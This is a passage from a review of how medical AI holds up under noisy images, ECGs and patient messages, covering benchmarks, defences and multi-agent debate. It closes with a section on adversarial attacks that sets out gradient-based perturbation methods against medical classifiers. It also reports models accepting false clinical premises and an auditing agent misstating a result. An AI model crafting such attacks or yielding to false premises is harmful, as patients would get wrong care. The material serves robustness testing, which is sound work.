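| Baseline drift | Breathing and other movement | The whole trace slowly rises and falls |
| Mains interference | Nearby power lines and equipment | A steady ripple at 50 or 60 cycles a second |
| Muscle noise | Electrical activity of other muscles | Fast, irregular jitter that can hide P waves |
| Loose electrode | Changing contact with the skin | Sudden jumps and false spikes |

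Filters remove drift and mains interference fairly well because these lie mostly at frequencies where the heartbeat signal is weak. A loose electrode is harder to deal with. According to *ARTA* (2026), it can produce spikes that resemble QRS complexes, so software detects beats that never happened and misses real ones.

Researchers state the strength of such noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

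signal-to-noise ratio = 20 × log₁₀(typical size of the ECG ÷ typical size of the noise)

The heart signal is ten times as large as the noise at 20 dB, about three times as large at 10 dB, and equal to it at 0 dB.

### Why a network can fail on a readable image

Suppose healthy tissue in an image has a fine texture, with pixel values that alternate between 100 and 110, and a lesion 30 pixels wide has a value of 140. A slight blur averages each pixel with its neighbour. The healthy tissue becomes a flat 105, but the lesion is still 35 units brighter and nearly as sharp. A radiologist would see the lesion at once, but the blur would have removed the alternating pattern that a network might have learned to use to recognise healthy tissue. Grain has the opposite effect, adding a fine pattern where there was none.

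Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) provide some support for this explanation in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. They found that common image defects suppress fine detail, and that medical images already contain less of it than ordinary photographs. These findings do not establish that a given network relied on the lost detail.

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing models with radiologists. Three radiologists set two strengths for each of 18 simulated defects. The milder one leaves the diagnostic features intact, and the stronger one makes diagnosis difficult but still feasible. The radiologists then reviewed the degraded images and removed about 8.3% of the question-and-image pairs because the defect had destroyed the evidence or the question gave away the answer. Across 40 language models that accept images, accuracy fell as the defects grew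 stronger. In one example, a model found a liver lesion on a clean CT image but missed it on a degraded copy where it was still visible.

The model was about as confident in the wrong answer as in the right one. Liu and colleagues measured confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how consistent the answers were. They report that models remained overconfident as their accuracy dropped. A system that abstains only when its answers disagree would therefore still give many of these wrong answers.

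### Benchmarks for images

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built *MedMNIST-C*, an early benchmark that spans many kinds of medical image. They added simulated defects to 12 public datasets at five strengths, choosing defects suited to each dataset, such as air bubbles on pathology slides and speckle in ultrasound. They trained five networks on clean images and scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies of the individual classes so that common classes do not dominate.

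| Network | Clean images (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. DenseNet121 scored 0.9 points higher than ViT-B/16 on clean images but 12.6 points lower on corrupted ones, so a hospital that compared only clean scores would have chosen the network that was less robust to corruption.

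*MoPET* (2026) reports a median loss of about 8 points on the same benchmark for three newer image models, DINOv3, DINO and CLIP. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because each image received one random defect or none. The loss depended little on which of the three models was used and more on the method of fine-tuning, which adapts a broadly trained model to a particular task. With one method, the median loss reached 19.3 points.

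*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 40 perturbations and eight kinds of imaging, and found that fine-tuning also affected robustness. In two models fine-tuned to outline organs and lesions, the perturbations reduced overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a mean of 0.025 when all parameters had been updated. The mean reduction was 0.048 with LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Most of the difference came from SAM-Med2D, where general defects such as blur reduced overlap by 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning. The corresponding reductions for MedSAM were 0.025 and 0.021.

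Cui and colleagues also asked image-reading language models questions about medical images. Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest clean accuracy, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points under perturbation, while MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1 points. A fine-tuned MedGemma fell from 65.4% to 22.3% when marking the location of a finding. Caption scores barely changed, but they count word sequences shared with a reference caption, so a caption that loses only the word "no" would still score well. The general-purpose models in this benchmark and MedQ-Deg date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

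### Benchmarks for heart recordings

ECG models appear to remain accurate under moderate noise. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) describes a test on 5,374 heartbeats in which random noise left accuracy essentially unchanged down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB. At 6 dB accuracy fell, mostly for beats that start in the ventricles and for two rare classes, which are the beats a doctor would least want to miss. Baseline drift did almost no harm because a filter removed it before the model ran.

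*Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) cites an average of about 10 dB for muscle noise in recordings from people going about their day. That is between the level where the heartbeat classifier's performance held steady and the level where it declined. The paper's atrial-fibrillation detector lost little performance at 10 dB.

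*TRACE* (2026) reports tests with strong drift, at roughly 3 dB, and without the standard filter that would have removed it. On two collections of recordings, the TRACE model beat every competitor trained in the same way when inputs were clean, had random noise or had leads masked. Under drift, ECGFounder, a model pretrained on other recordings, did better. A hospital therefore needs to know which filters run before the model it is buying.

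### How well synthetic noise predicts real noise

In all of these benchmarks, researchers added the defects themselves. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026) explains that this is done for ECGs because measuring the error of a restored signal requires a clean version of the same recording, which rarely exists for a naturally noisy one. A common compromise is to record real artefacts separately and add them to clean ECGs, but simple addition cannot reproduce the signal from an electrode that has come off and no longer picks up the heart.

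Evidence from naturally degraded ECGs agrees with the synthetic tests. In *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025), a classifier that separated atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm in 9,905 real recordings became less accurate as measured signal quality fell. However, the quality score came from anomaly-detection software, which might mistake an unusual heartbeat for noise. *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) describes this kind of error in another quality model, which tended to fail on beats with abnormal shapes. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from patients whose ECGs are harder to classify. A clinic that used such a score to reject recordings could also reject some because the heartbeat was unusual.

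The MR-ART dataset contains three MRI scans of each of 144 volunteers, one taken while they kept still and two while they deliberately moved their heads, according to *DIMA* (2025). *DIMA* cautions that patients' unintended movements are often less regular. *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data* compares simulated movement with these scans. The standard simulation moved the head at random, and its images matched the real ones better once the researchers specified the rotation, the timing of each movement and the direction in which the scanner recorded lines of data. A default simulator can therefore give a misleading estimate for a particular scanner and kind of movement.

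Outside medicine, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models' accuracy on artificially corrupted street scenes with their accuracy in real bad weather and darkness, and found correlations between 0.69 and 0.86, depending on the measure. Correlations in this range account for about half to three quarters of the variation between models. If medicine is similar, synthetic tests are useful for choosing between models, but a hospital should not treat an 8-point loss in a benchmark as a forecast of the loss in its own clinic.

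### Training on corrupted copies

The simplest defence is augmentation, which adds corrupted copies of the training images, with their original labels, so that the model learns to give the same answer for both versions. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025) describes a similar method for ECGs, which separates the slow drift from each recording and adds it to another patient's heartbeat, so that the model learns not to rely on drift for diagnosis.

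Di Salvo and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet18, with the same simulated defects that they used for testing. Its average AUROC on corrupted images rose by 9.2 points, from 84.1 to 93.3. When they tested it only on categories of defect left out of training, for instance on blur after training on noise and colour changes, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 points from RandAugment, a generic augmentation method. Training on specific defects therefore helps much more than generic augmentation only if the developer predicts the defects correctly.

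### ModelAuditor

Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, tried to automate that prediction. Their tool, ModelAuditor, uses a language model to ask the developer where a classifier will run. It then selects measures, picks defects from a catalogue of 22 perturbations, tests the classifier on them and recommends augmentations for retraining. An audit takes less than ten minutes on a laptop and costs under 50 US cents.

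They tried it in three scenarios, each with four networks. In the first, networks that detect cancer spread in lymph-node slides were applied to slides from a hospital absent from their training data. In the second, networks trained on one American collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, were applied to another, ChestX-ray14. In the third, networks trained on skin images from Vienna were applied to images from a practice in Queensland.

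Kuhn and Buettner say that the recommendations recover 15–25% of the performance lost in such moves, but they do not define this percentage. A share of lost performance would be

share recovered = (score after retraining − score before) ÷ (score at a familiar hospital − score before)

where both "before" and "after" refer to the new hospital. Their balanced-accuracy results for the lymph-node slides, in per cent, allow this calculation:

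| Network | Familiar hospital | New hospital, no augmentation | New hospital, generic AutoAugment | New hospital, ModelAuditor | Share recovered by ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 98.88 | 87.05 | 91.81 | 95.28 | 70% |
| ResNet152 | 98.95 | 88.49 | 93.45 | 94.88 | 61% |
| VGG19 | 98.92 | 95.18 | 96.21 | 96.25 | 29% |
| ViT | 98.28 | 73.76 | 86.39 | 88.44 | 60% |

The shares range from 29% to 70%, well above the advertised figure. The "15%" probably refers to the vision transformer's gain of 14.7 percentage points. The "25%" seems to come from the skin images, where the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, improved by up to 24% relative to the unaugmented network. Neither gain is a share of lost performance. That share can't be calculated for the skin images, because the networks needed all of the Vienna images for training,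 which left no test set from the same source.

The comparison with AutoAugment is a better guide to ModelAuditor's value. ModelAuditor's advantage was small on chest X-rays, between 0.1 and 0.7 points of AUROC. It was larger on skin images, partly because AutoAugment lowered AUROC in three of the four networks, including a drop from 80.1 to 68.5 in the vision transformer. On familiar data, ModelAuditor's augmentations caused a loss of at most 0.25 points on the lymph-node slides and a gain of 2 to 4 points on the chest X-rays.

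ModelAuditor's written reports also need checking. In a separate audit of a melanoma classifier, modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The report warned that the model "would miss every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means it misses more than half.

### Denoising before prediction

A hospital can also clean the input instead of changing the model. This works well if the noise and the signal are easy to separate, as with baseline drift. For more complicated defects, developers train a second network to turn degraded images into clean ones. *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss* (2026) reports that a network trained on real movement artefacts generally restored clinical scans better than one trained on simulated artefacts.

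A denoiser can remove real lesions or add false ones because it fills in unclear areas with what was common in its training data. Suppose that a faint bright spot in a noisy scan could be either noise or a lesion 40 units brighter than its surroundings, and that 95% of such spots in the training data were noise. A denoiser trained to minimise the average squared error will return the average of the possibilities, 0.05 × 40 = 2 units, so the lesion practically vanishes. Other denoisers are trained to produce sharp, realistic images, and so tend to output one possibility instead of the average. If such a denoiser was trained on scans of cancer patients, in whom 60% of such spots were lesions, it might add a complete lesion to a healthy person's scan. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever a denoiser has to guess. In both cases, the diagnostic model receives a clean-looking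 image that misrepresents the patient's condition.

Removing artefacts from an image can also remove detail. In *Evaluation of motion artefact reduction depending on the artefacts' directions*, one type of network reduced movement artefacts in head MRI but left the images blurry, with much lower resolution. Scores for overall image quality would hardly change if a lesion a few pixels wide went missing. A hospital should therefore run the denoiser on clean scans with known small lesions and on clean scans without any, then count how many lesions disappear from the first set and how many appear in the second.

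### Adapting the model at the time of use

In their overview of radiology, Mamun and colleagues name test-time augmentation and domain adaptation as ways to make image models more robust, but they don't report gains from either. Test-time augmentation runs the model on several slightly altered copies of an image and averages the answers. This makes the result less sensitive to the exact position of the pixels, but it cannot restore detail lost to blur, and using ten copies takes ten times the computation.

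Other methods adjust the model to recent inputs. If a new scanner makes every film 20 units brighter, software can subtract the new average brightness and remove the shift. But if pneumonia also brightens films, and one afternoon's films come mostly from a pneumonia ward, the disease raises the average too. Subtracting that average then removes some of the evidence of pneumonia, even if the films contain no noise. A model that keeps adjusting itself is also no longer exactly the one the hospital tested.

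A safer approach is to adapt the model once, before use. Imam and colleagues did this with LoRA, using a tenth of the clean training images from five kinds of imaging. For blood-cell images, the adapted model's errors were 24% of those made by CLIP, a general image model, when the images were clean and 70% when they were corrupted. For photographs of the retina, the figures were 95% and 134%. Adaptation improved the results on clean images, but its advantage shrank or reversed under corruption, which fits the finding of Cui and colleagues that models tuned with LoRA are sensitive to noise. The comparison also favours the adapted model, because it had learned from labelled examples of the test tasks and CLIP had not.

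### Features that do not depend on the scanner

Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, offer a causal argument for a more ambitious defence. They describe a patient's data with three equations:

D = f(R, U₁)  X = g(D, A, U₂)  Y = h(D, U₃)

The disease state D depends on risk factors R, such as smoking. The image X depends on the disease and on the acquisition A, which includes the scanner and its settings. The outcome Y depends on the disease alone, and the U terms stand for chance. Replacing the scanner changes A and therefore X, but not D or Y, so it should not change the prediction either. Das and Tan conclude that a model should rely on features Z that are independent of A given D, meaning that among patients with the same disease state, the features should have the same distribution whichever scanner the hospital uses.

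The argument is sound for a change of colour or brightness, but the condition is not sufficient, because features that ignore the image completely also satisfy it. Meeting the condition can also discard diagnostic information. Suppose a low-dose scanner hides all nodules smaller than 5 mm. Features with the same distribution on every scanner would then have to ignore small nodules on the good scanners too. Das and Tan present a conceptual framework without experiments, so they do not measure this loss.

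Pathology images vary naturally between hospitals and scanners, which makes them a practical test of robustness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) finds that most of the ten models it examines group images more clearly by hospital than by tissue type or disease. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) compared images of the same slides from several scanners and found that the scanner still influenced the models. To reduce this effect, they propose a contrastive loss, which penalises a model during training for giving different features to images that should match.

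A later experiment, reported in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), measures the gain from contrastive training with a robustness index. The index is high when the images a model treats as most similar share their biology, and low when they share only a hospital. The data, described in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), cover 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The index rose for every model, by 0.048 to 0.366, and the models tended to converge at about 0.9. On one of the three datasets, similar images became slightly less likely to share a biological class. The drawback expected from the low-dose example was therefore small here, perhaps because a different stain changes the colour of a cell without hiding it.

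## Noise in clinical notes and patients' messages

Noise is harder to add gradually to text than to an image, where a small change to every pixel leaves the picture looking much the same. The usual measure of difference between two strings is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. "Hypertenshun" is two edits from "hypertension", and any reader will understand it. "Hypotension" is also two edits away, but it means low blood pressure instead of high. Two edits turn Taxol, a cancer drug, into Paxil, an antidepressant, and one extra zero turns 5 mg into 50 mg. Conversely, "denies chest pain" and "says his chest does not hurt" are many edits apart but carry the same information.

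Software that compares the meanings of words does not reliably detect when a change to a text alters the facts. It can represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually surround it, but "hypertension" and "hypotension" occur in similar sentences and so tend to get similar numbers. Somebody with clinical knowledge has to judge whether any change beyond simple formatting preserves the facts.

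Language models are also sensitive to changes that people barely notice. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives the model a number for each. A familiar word may be a single token while its misspelling becomes several, and capitals or extra spaces can also change the numbers. Models often handle these variations because their training text contained many of them, but their answers may still change.

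### Five kinds of text noise

Suppose a patient writes: "I am 58, I take warfarin, and my stools have been black since Tuesday." Warfarin prevents blood clots, and black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach or gut, so this patient needs medical care quickly. Noise could alter the message in five ways:

| Kind of noise | The same message |
|---|---|
| Spelling and formatting | "i am 58,  i take warfrin and my stools have been blak since tuesday" |
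| Wording and register | "Hey, so I'm 58 and on warfarin and, wow, my poo has been really black since Tuesday!" |
| Irrelevant detail | "I am 58, I moved house last month, I take warfarin, and my stools have been black since Tuesday." |
| False premise | "I am 58, I take warfarin, and my stools have been black since Tuesday. Warfarin always does that, so I can wait, can't I?" |
| Dictation or copying error | Dictated: "I am 58, I take warfarin, and my stools have been back since Tuesday." Copied from last month's note: "58-year-old on warfarin, stools normal." |

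The misspelt and colloquial versions keep all the evidence. The version with added detail does too, provided the detail is irrelevant. A mention of iron tablets, for example, would have been evidence, because they can harmlessly turn stools black. The version with a false premise keeps the facts but adds a wrong conclusion.

Dictation and copying errors can erase a fact from a note. A spelling checker will not flag "back" in place of "black", because "back" is a correctly spelt word, although a careful reader might guess what the patient said. The copied note looks normal, and neither a doctor nor a model could tell from it that the patient had reported black stools. The only defence is to compare the note with another source, such as the patient's own account. None of the tests described below includes errors of this kind.

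### GAPS and its graded levels

*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) arranges some of these changes on a scale from P0, a clean question, to P3. The benchmark's 92 questions about lung cancer are based on an American treatment guideline and range from factual recall to decisions about a particular patient and cases where the evidence is limited. The table shows the levels and the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, on the decision questions.

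| Level | Change to the question | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | None | – | 0.62 |
| P1 | Vague or mixed terms | "Kidneys not great" for reduced kidney function | Moderate loss |
| P2 | Plausible but irrelevant details | Extra laboratory values | 0.60 |
| P3 | Misleading premise | "SGLT2 inhibitors are safer, so metformin cannot be used?" | 0.33 |

Each answer earns credit for the points it should contain and loses credit for errors:

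score = (credit for required points − penalties for errors) ÷ maximum credit

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a single dangerous recommendation reduces it to 0. Three language models act as judges and decide by majority vote. Their decisions agreed with those of five senior clinicians 90% of the time.

Gemini's score barely changed when the question contained irrelevant details, but almost halved when it contained a false premise. There are only 17 decision questions, so the drop of 0.29 is equivalent to about five answers going from full marks to zero. Vague wording, which Chen and colleagues class as "light" noise, did more harm than the irrelevant details they class as "moderate", especially where the evidence was limited. The noise levels therefore do not reliably predict how much harm an alteration does.

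Chen and colleagues created the false premises by either reversing a recommendation that the answer should contain or describing an unsafe treatment as already under way. The reversed recommendations did more harm, possibly because medical texts contain many explicit warnings about unsafe treatments, whereas a reversed recommendation resembles ordinary advice.

Chen and colleagues describe the weakness as common to current models, but they report results by perturbation level only for Gemini. They tested four other models on clean questions, where decision scores ranged from 0.42 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.68 for GPT-5. These scores do not measure how well the models resist a false premise.

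Other work suggests that the problem is not unique to Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that language models did not reliably resist illogical requests about medicines, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the error. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were less accurate when the prompt presented an outside opinion assertively. It sensibly recommends hedged language in prompts, but a doctor who is confident in a wrong opinion is unlikely to hedge.

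### Tone, spacing and gender in patients' messages

The most detailed evidence on spelling and wording comes from *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers used about 200 patient cases. Some were generated summaries of cancer patients with a question attached, and others were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The researchers left out conditions that depend on sex, such as prostate cancer, and altered each message in nine ways without changing the medical content.

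They then gave the messages to GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. From each reply they extracted three answers: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should receive a resource such as a laboratory test. Language models can answer the same text differently from one run to the next, so the researchers also reran the unaltered messages to measure how often this happened, and counted only the changes beyond that rate.

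The table shows results for the question about managing at home, in percentage points above the background rate and averaged over the four models. "Less care" means the advice switched to managing at home. The last column includes only the switches where clinicians had judged that the patient needed more care.

| Alteration | Any change in advice | Less care | Less care, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
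| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Typing errors and lower-case text changed the advice about equally often, but most of the additional changes after lower-casing were towards less care, while few of those after typing errors were. Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy did not change, even though more patients were wrongly advised to stay at home.

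MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but in the paper that figure covers changes in both directions. Self-management advice increased by about 5 points. The paper also does not claim that any particular alteration will reliably shift advice in one direction.

The alterations affected women more than men. When extra spaces were inserted, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Gaps also appeared when the researchers removed gender markers and grouped patients by the gender the model inferred. Removing "she" and "her" from a message is therefore not enough to make the advice independent of gender.

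In a second experiment, the same models diagnosed 1,333 cases, most from medical examination questions. The researchers presented the cases either as written descriptions or through simulated conversations. Seven of the alterations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5.2 to 9.1 points. The average loss was 7.5 points for written descriptions and 7.6 points for conversations with several turns, which does not support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. The change of task more likely explains why accuracy fell here but held steady overall in the first experiment.

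Some apparent changes in advice may be errors by Llama-3-8B, the smallest model in the test, which rewrote the messages for tone and gender and extracted the yes-or-no answers from the replies. The researchers checked only samples of this work by hand. The colourful versions were about 10 to 15% longer than the originals, so tone may not account for their whole effect. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now old models, and newer ones may give more consistent advice.

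### Whether people are steadier readers

A doctor's judgement may also depend on a patient's tone. The same group tested this in a follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), in which 36 medical students and four language models answered the three questions about care for 800 texts. The researchers report that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students.

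That conclusion depends on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. Mutual information is low when answers change, but also when nearly all answers are the same, because there is then little to predict. The models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommends it for 2% of patients and never changes an answer would score only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it for 40% of patients and changes 15% of the answers, equally in both directions, would score higher, at 0.37 bits, despite being less stable.

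The design also makes the students look less consistent than they are. No student saw two versions of the same case, so the comparison is between different people, who disagree even about identical texts. The students may well be steadier than the models, but flip rates from readers who judged both versions, some weeks apart, would be better evidence.

### False claims in the style of a discharge note

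Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, studied how models handle false medical claims and published their results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes three sources of text: common health myths from Reddit, 300 short scenarios written by physicians, and real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added to each. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. A model failed if it accepted a false claim instead of flagging it.

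Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports 20 models, both open-source and proprietary. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports more than 3.4 million prompts, whereas Mount Sinai reports nine models and over a million prompts. According to Live Science, the models accepted false claims about a third of the time overall, but about 9% of the time when the claims were in casual, Reddit-style language and 46% when they were in the style of a discharge note.

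Omar's explanation is that models have learned to associate clinical language with authority and respond to whether a text sounds trustworthy. The gap between 9% and 46% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two styles contained different claims. The discharge notes contained newly invented advice and the casual texts contained existing myths, although Live Science describes the comparison as putting the exact same claim into both styles. A model may have encountered published refutations of many popular myths in training, but none exist for advice that a researcher has just made up. Separating style from content would require testing every claim in both styles.

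The study also found low acceptance for the scenarios that physicians had written, so professional wording alone does not seem to be enough to get a false statement accepted. A discharge note also surrounds its one false sentence with a long and accurate record, which may make the sentence harder to spot. *The Medium is the Message* provides better evidence that form matters, because it held the medical content fixed and changed only the presentation. The effects it found were much smaller than the gap in the Mount Sinai study.

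Omar and colleagues also presented the claims with ten kinds of faulty argument. Most lowered acceptance or left it about the same, and Omar told Live Science that models have learned to distrust the rhetoric of internet arguments. However, appeals to authority raised acceptance, which fits the earlier finding about assertive opinions. Smaller models were generally more susceptible. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable settings inside a model, accepted over 45% of false claims on average, while most of those with more than 30 billion accepted under 25%. The 46% figure for discharge notes averages very different models, so it is a poor estimate for any one product.

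### Cleaning or rewriting the text

Extra spaces reduced the models' diagnostic accuracy by up to 9.1 points in the MIT experiment. Every system that processes patients' messages should delete them, which ordinary software can do instantly without losing any meaning. Correcting spelling is riskier. "Paxol", for example, is one letter away from both Paxil and Taxol, and a program that silently picks the more common drug could substitute the wrong one without readers knowing. It would be safer to ask the patient.

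A language model could also rewrite the whole message in neutral prose. The MIT diagnosis experiment tested this indirectly in one version, where a model summarised the conversation for the diagnosing model. The summary did not reliably reduce the loss of accuracy. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 7.5 points with the summary and 6.5 without it, while extra spaces lowered it by 7.8 points with the summary and 9.1 without it. The researchers had not designed the summary as a defence, so a dedicated rewriting step might do better.

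Rewriting can also affect the people who read the result. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, the medical students recommended more self-management and fewer tests when they saw a case as a summary by GPT-4 or as a simulated conversation, and they agreed with each other least about the summaries. A rewritten message may make the model's output more consistent while changing the judgement of the clinician who is supposed to check that output. The clinician should at least be able to see the patient's own words. Rewriting also requires an extra model run before the main one can start.

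### Asking several ways

Another option is to ask the model the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. If each wording independently produces a wrong answer 10% of the time, the majority of five will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the patient's message contains a false premise, all five versions will probably contain it too, so the errors are no longer independent. The method is therefore best suited to noise in spelling, formatting and tone.

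Comparing the answers is useful even without a vote, because disagreement can be a reason to pass the case to a person. However, a model can be consistently wrong, as with the degraded images in *MedQ-Deg*. Running five wordings takes about five times the computation, though the extra delay can be small if the hospital has enough hardware to run them all at once.

### Groups of agents that check each other

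Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health*, replaced one large model with ten small ones that debate a case. Three agents reason about the diagnosis, three look up medical evidence, two check for unsafe advice and two judge the result. The debate runs for several rounds but stops early if no agent adds a substantial argument. They compared one version, built from copies of Llama-3.2-3B, with Llama-3-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the ten agents combined.

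| System | Licensing-exam questions (%) | Difficult diagnostic cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B alone | 59.8 | 42.4 |
| Ten agents, majority vote without debate | 74.8 | 52.1 |
| Debate without the evidence agents | 78.9 | 54.0 |
| Full debate | 84.6 | 64.9 |

These scores are for clean inputs. Meng and colleagues also tested the systems with linguistic noise and with misleading distractors, and present those results in a chart without numerical values. The single models lost accuracy under both, and lost more under distractors. The group's accuracy stayed close to its clean level under linguistic noise and fell only slightly under distractors. The group's results also varied less across five runs of the same difficult cases, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 4.2 for Llama-3-70B.

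On clean inputs, debate did better than a simple vote, but much of the benefit came from looking things up. Without the evidence agents, the group lost almost half of its advantage on the difficult cases. Removing the safety agents lowered the score by only about 1 point on the exam questions and 4 on the difficult cases. A single model with access to the same medical sources would have been a fairer comparison. Llama-3-70B also dates from 2024, and a stronger model might not benefit as much.

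Agents built from copies of one model may all make the same mistakes, such as accepting a false statement that sounds clinical. A group that mixed Llama models with Alibaba's Qwen models scored 70.5% on the difficult cases, better than either kind alone. Looking up evidence probably protects better against false premises than debate alone, since the content of a drug label or guideline does not depend on how the message presents the facts. Mount Sinai likewise recommends checks against external evidence before developers build such models into clinical tools.

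The full debate took 59 to 64 seconds per question, compared with about 28 seconds for the large single models. It needed roughly a fifth more computation but about a third less memory, which could let a hospital run it on cheaper machines and keep patients' data on site. Meng and colleagues consider the delay unsuitable for emergency triage, intensive-care monitoring and live chat, but acceptable for reviewing complex cases. A written message to a clinic falls in between. An extra half-minute makes no difference if a nurse will answer within the day, but for the patient with black stools, a simple rule about warfarin and bleeding should raise an alarm without waiting for the debate to finish.

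## Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation comes from a deliberate search for the input change that will mislead a model most, unlike accidental errors such as motion blur and typos. An attacker might run this search to cheat, or a developer might use it to find a model's weaknesses before a hospital relies on the model.

### The worst change within a limit

During training, a developer adjusts a model's settings to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. An attacker leaves the settings alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. This would be trivial without a limit, because the attacker could swap in another patient's film. The usual limit is a cap ε (epsilon) on how far any pixel may move:

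maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, x the clean image, y the correct answer and δ the perturbation. Pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so ε = 0.02 lets each pixel change by up to 2% of the range, a change people generally can't see.

No one can try every combination of pixel changes, but the fast gradient method needs only one calculation. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

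x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient is only accurate close to x, and a network's response may bend before the pixels have moved that far. The iterated form, called projected gradient descent, therefore takes many steps of a smaller size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Π limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most ε. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* calls projected gradient descent, which uses this step, the most common algorithm for attacks under such a limit.

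Both methods require the model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internal details. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these details but may compute the perturbation on a substitute model, hoping that it also fools the real one.

### A worked example with 10,000 pixels

Suppose a linear model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts the score to a risk of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). One patient's score is −1, which gives a risk of 27%.

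With ε = 0.02, the attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change adds only 0.0002 to the score, but they all push in the same direction:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0

The score rises from −1 to +1 and the predicted risk from 27% to 73%, although no pixel changes by more than 2% of its range.

If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each pixel's 0.02 change, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. The risk stays at about 27%. To raise this patient's risk past 50%, at least 7,500 of the 10,000 pixels would have to move in the harmful direction. Coin tosses would give about 5,000, with a typical variation of 50, so this will practically never happen by chance.

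Real artefacts fall between these extremes. A badly calibrated scanner might brighten every pixel by 0.02. If half the weights are positive and half negative, the effects cancel exactly. If 60% are positive, the score rises by 0.4 and the risk reaches 35%. The artefact's size therefore sets only an upper limit on the effect, which also depends on how the artefact's pattern lines up with the weights.

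### Attacks on image networks

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* reports attacks on three networks, which detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The researchers tested invisible perturbations, computed in 20 steps with ε = 0.02, and visible patches, computed to mislead the network wherever they appear in an image. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

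| Input | Retina | Chest | Skin |
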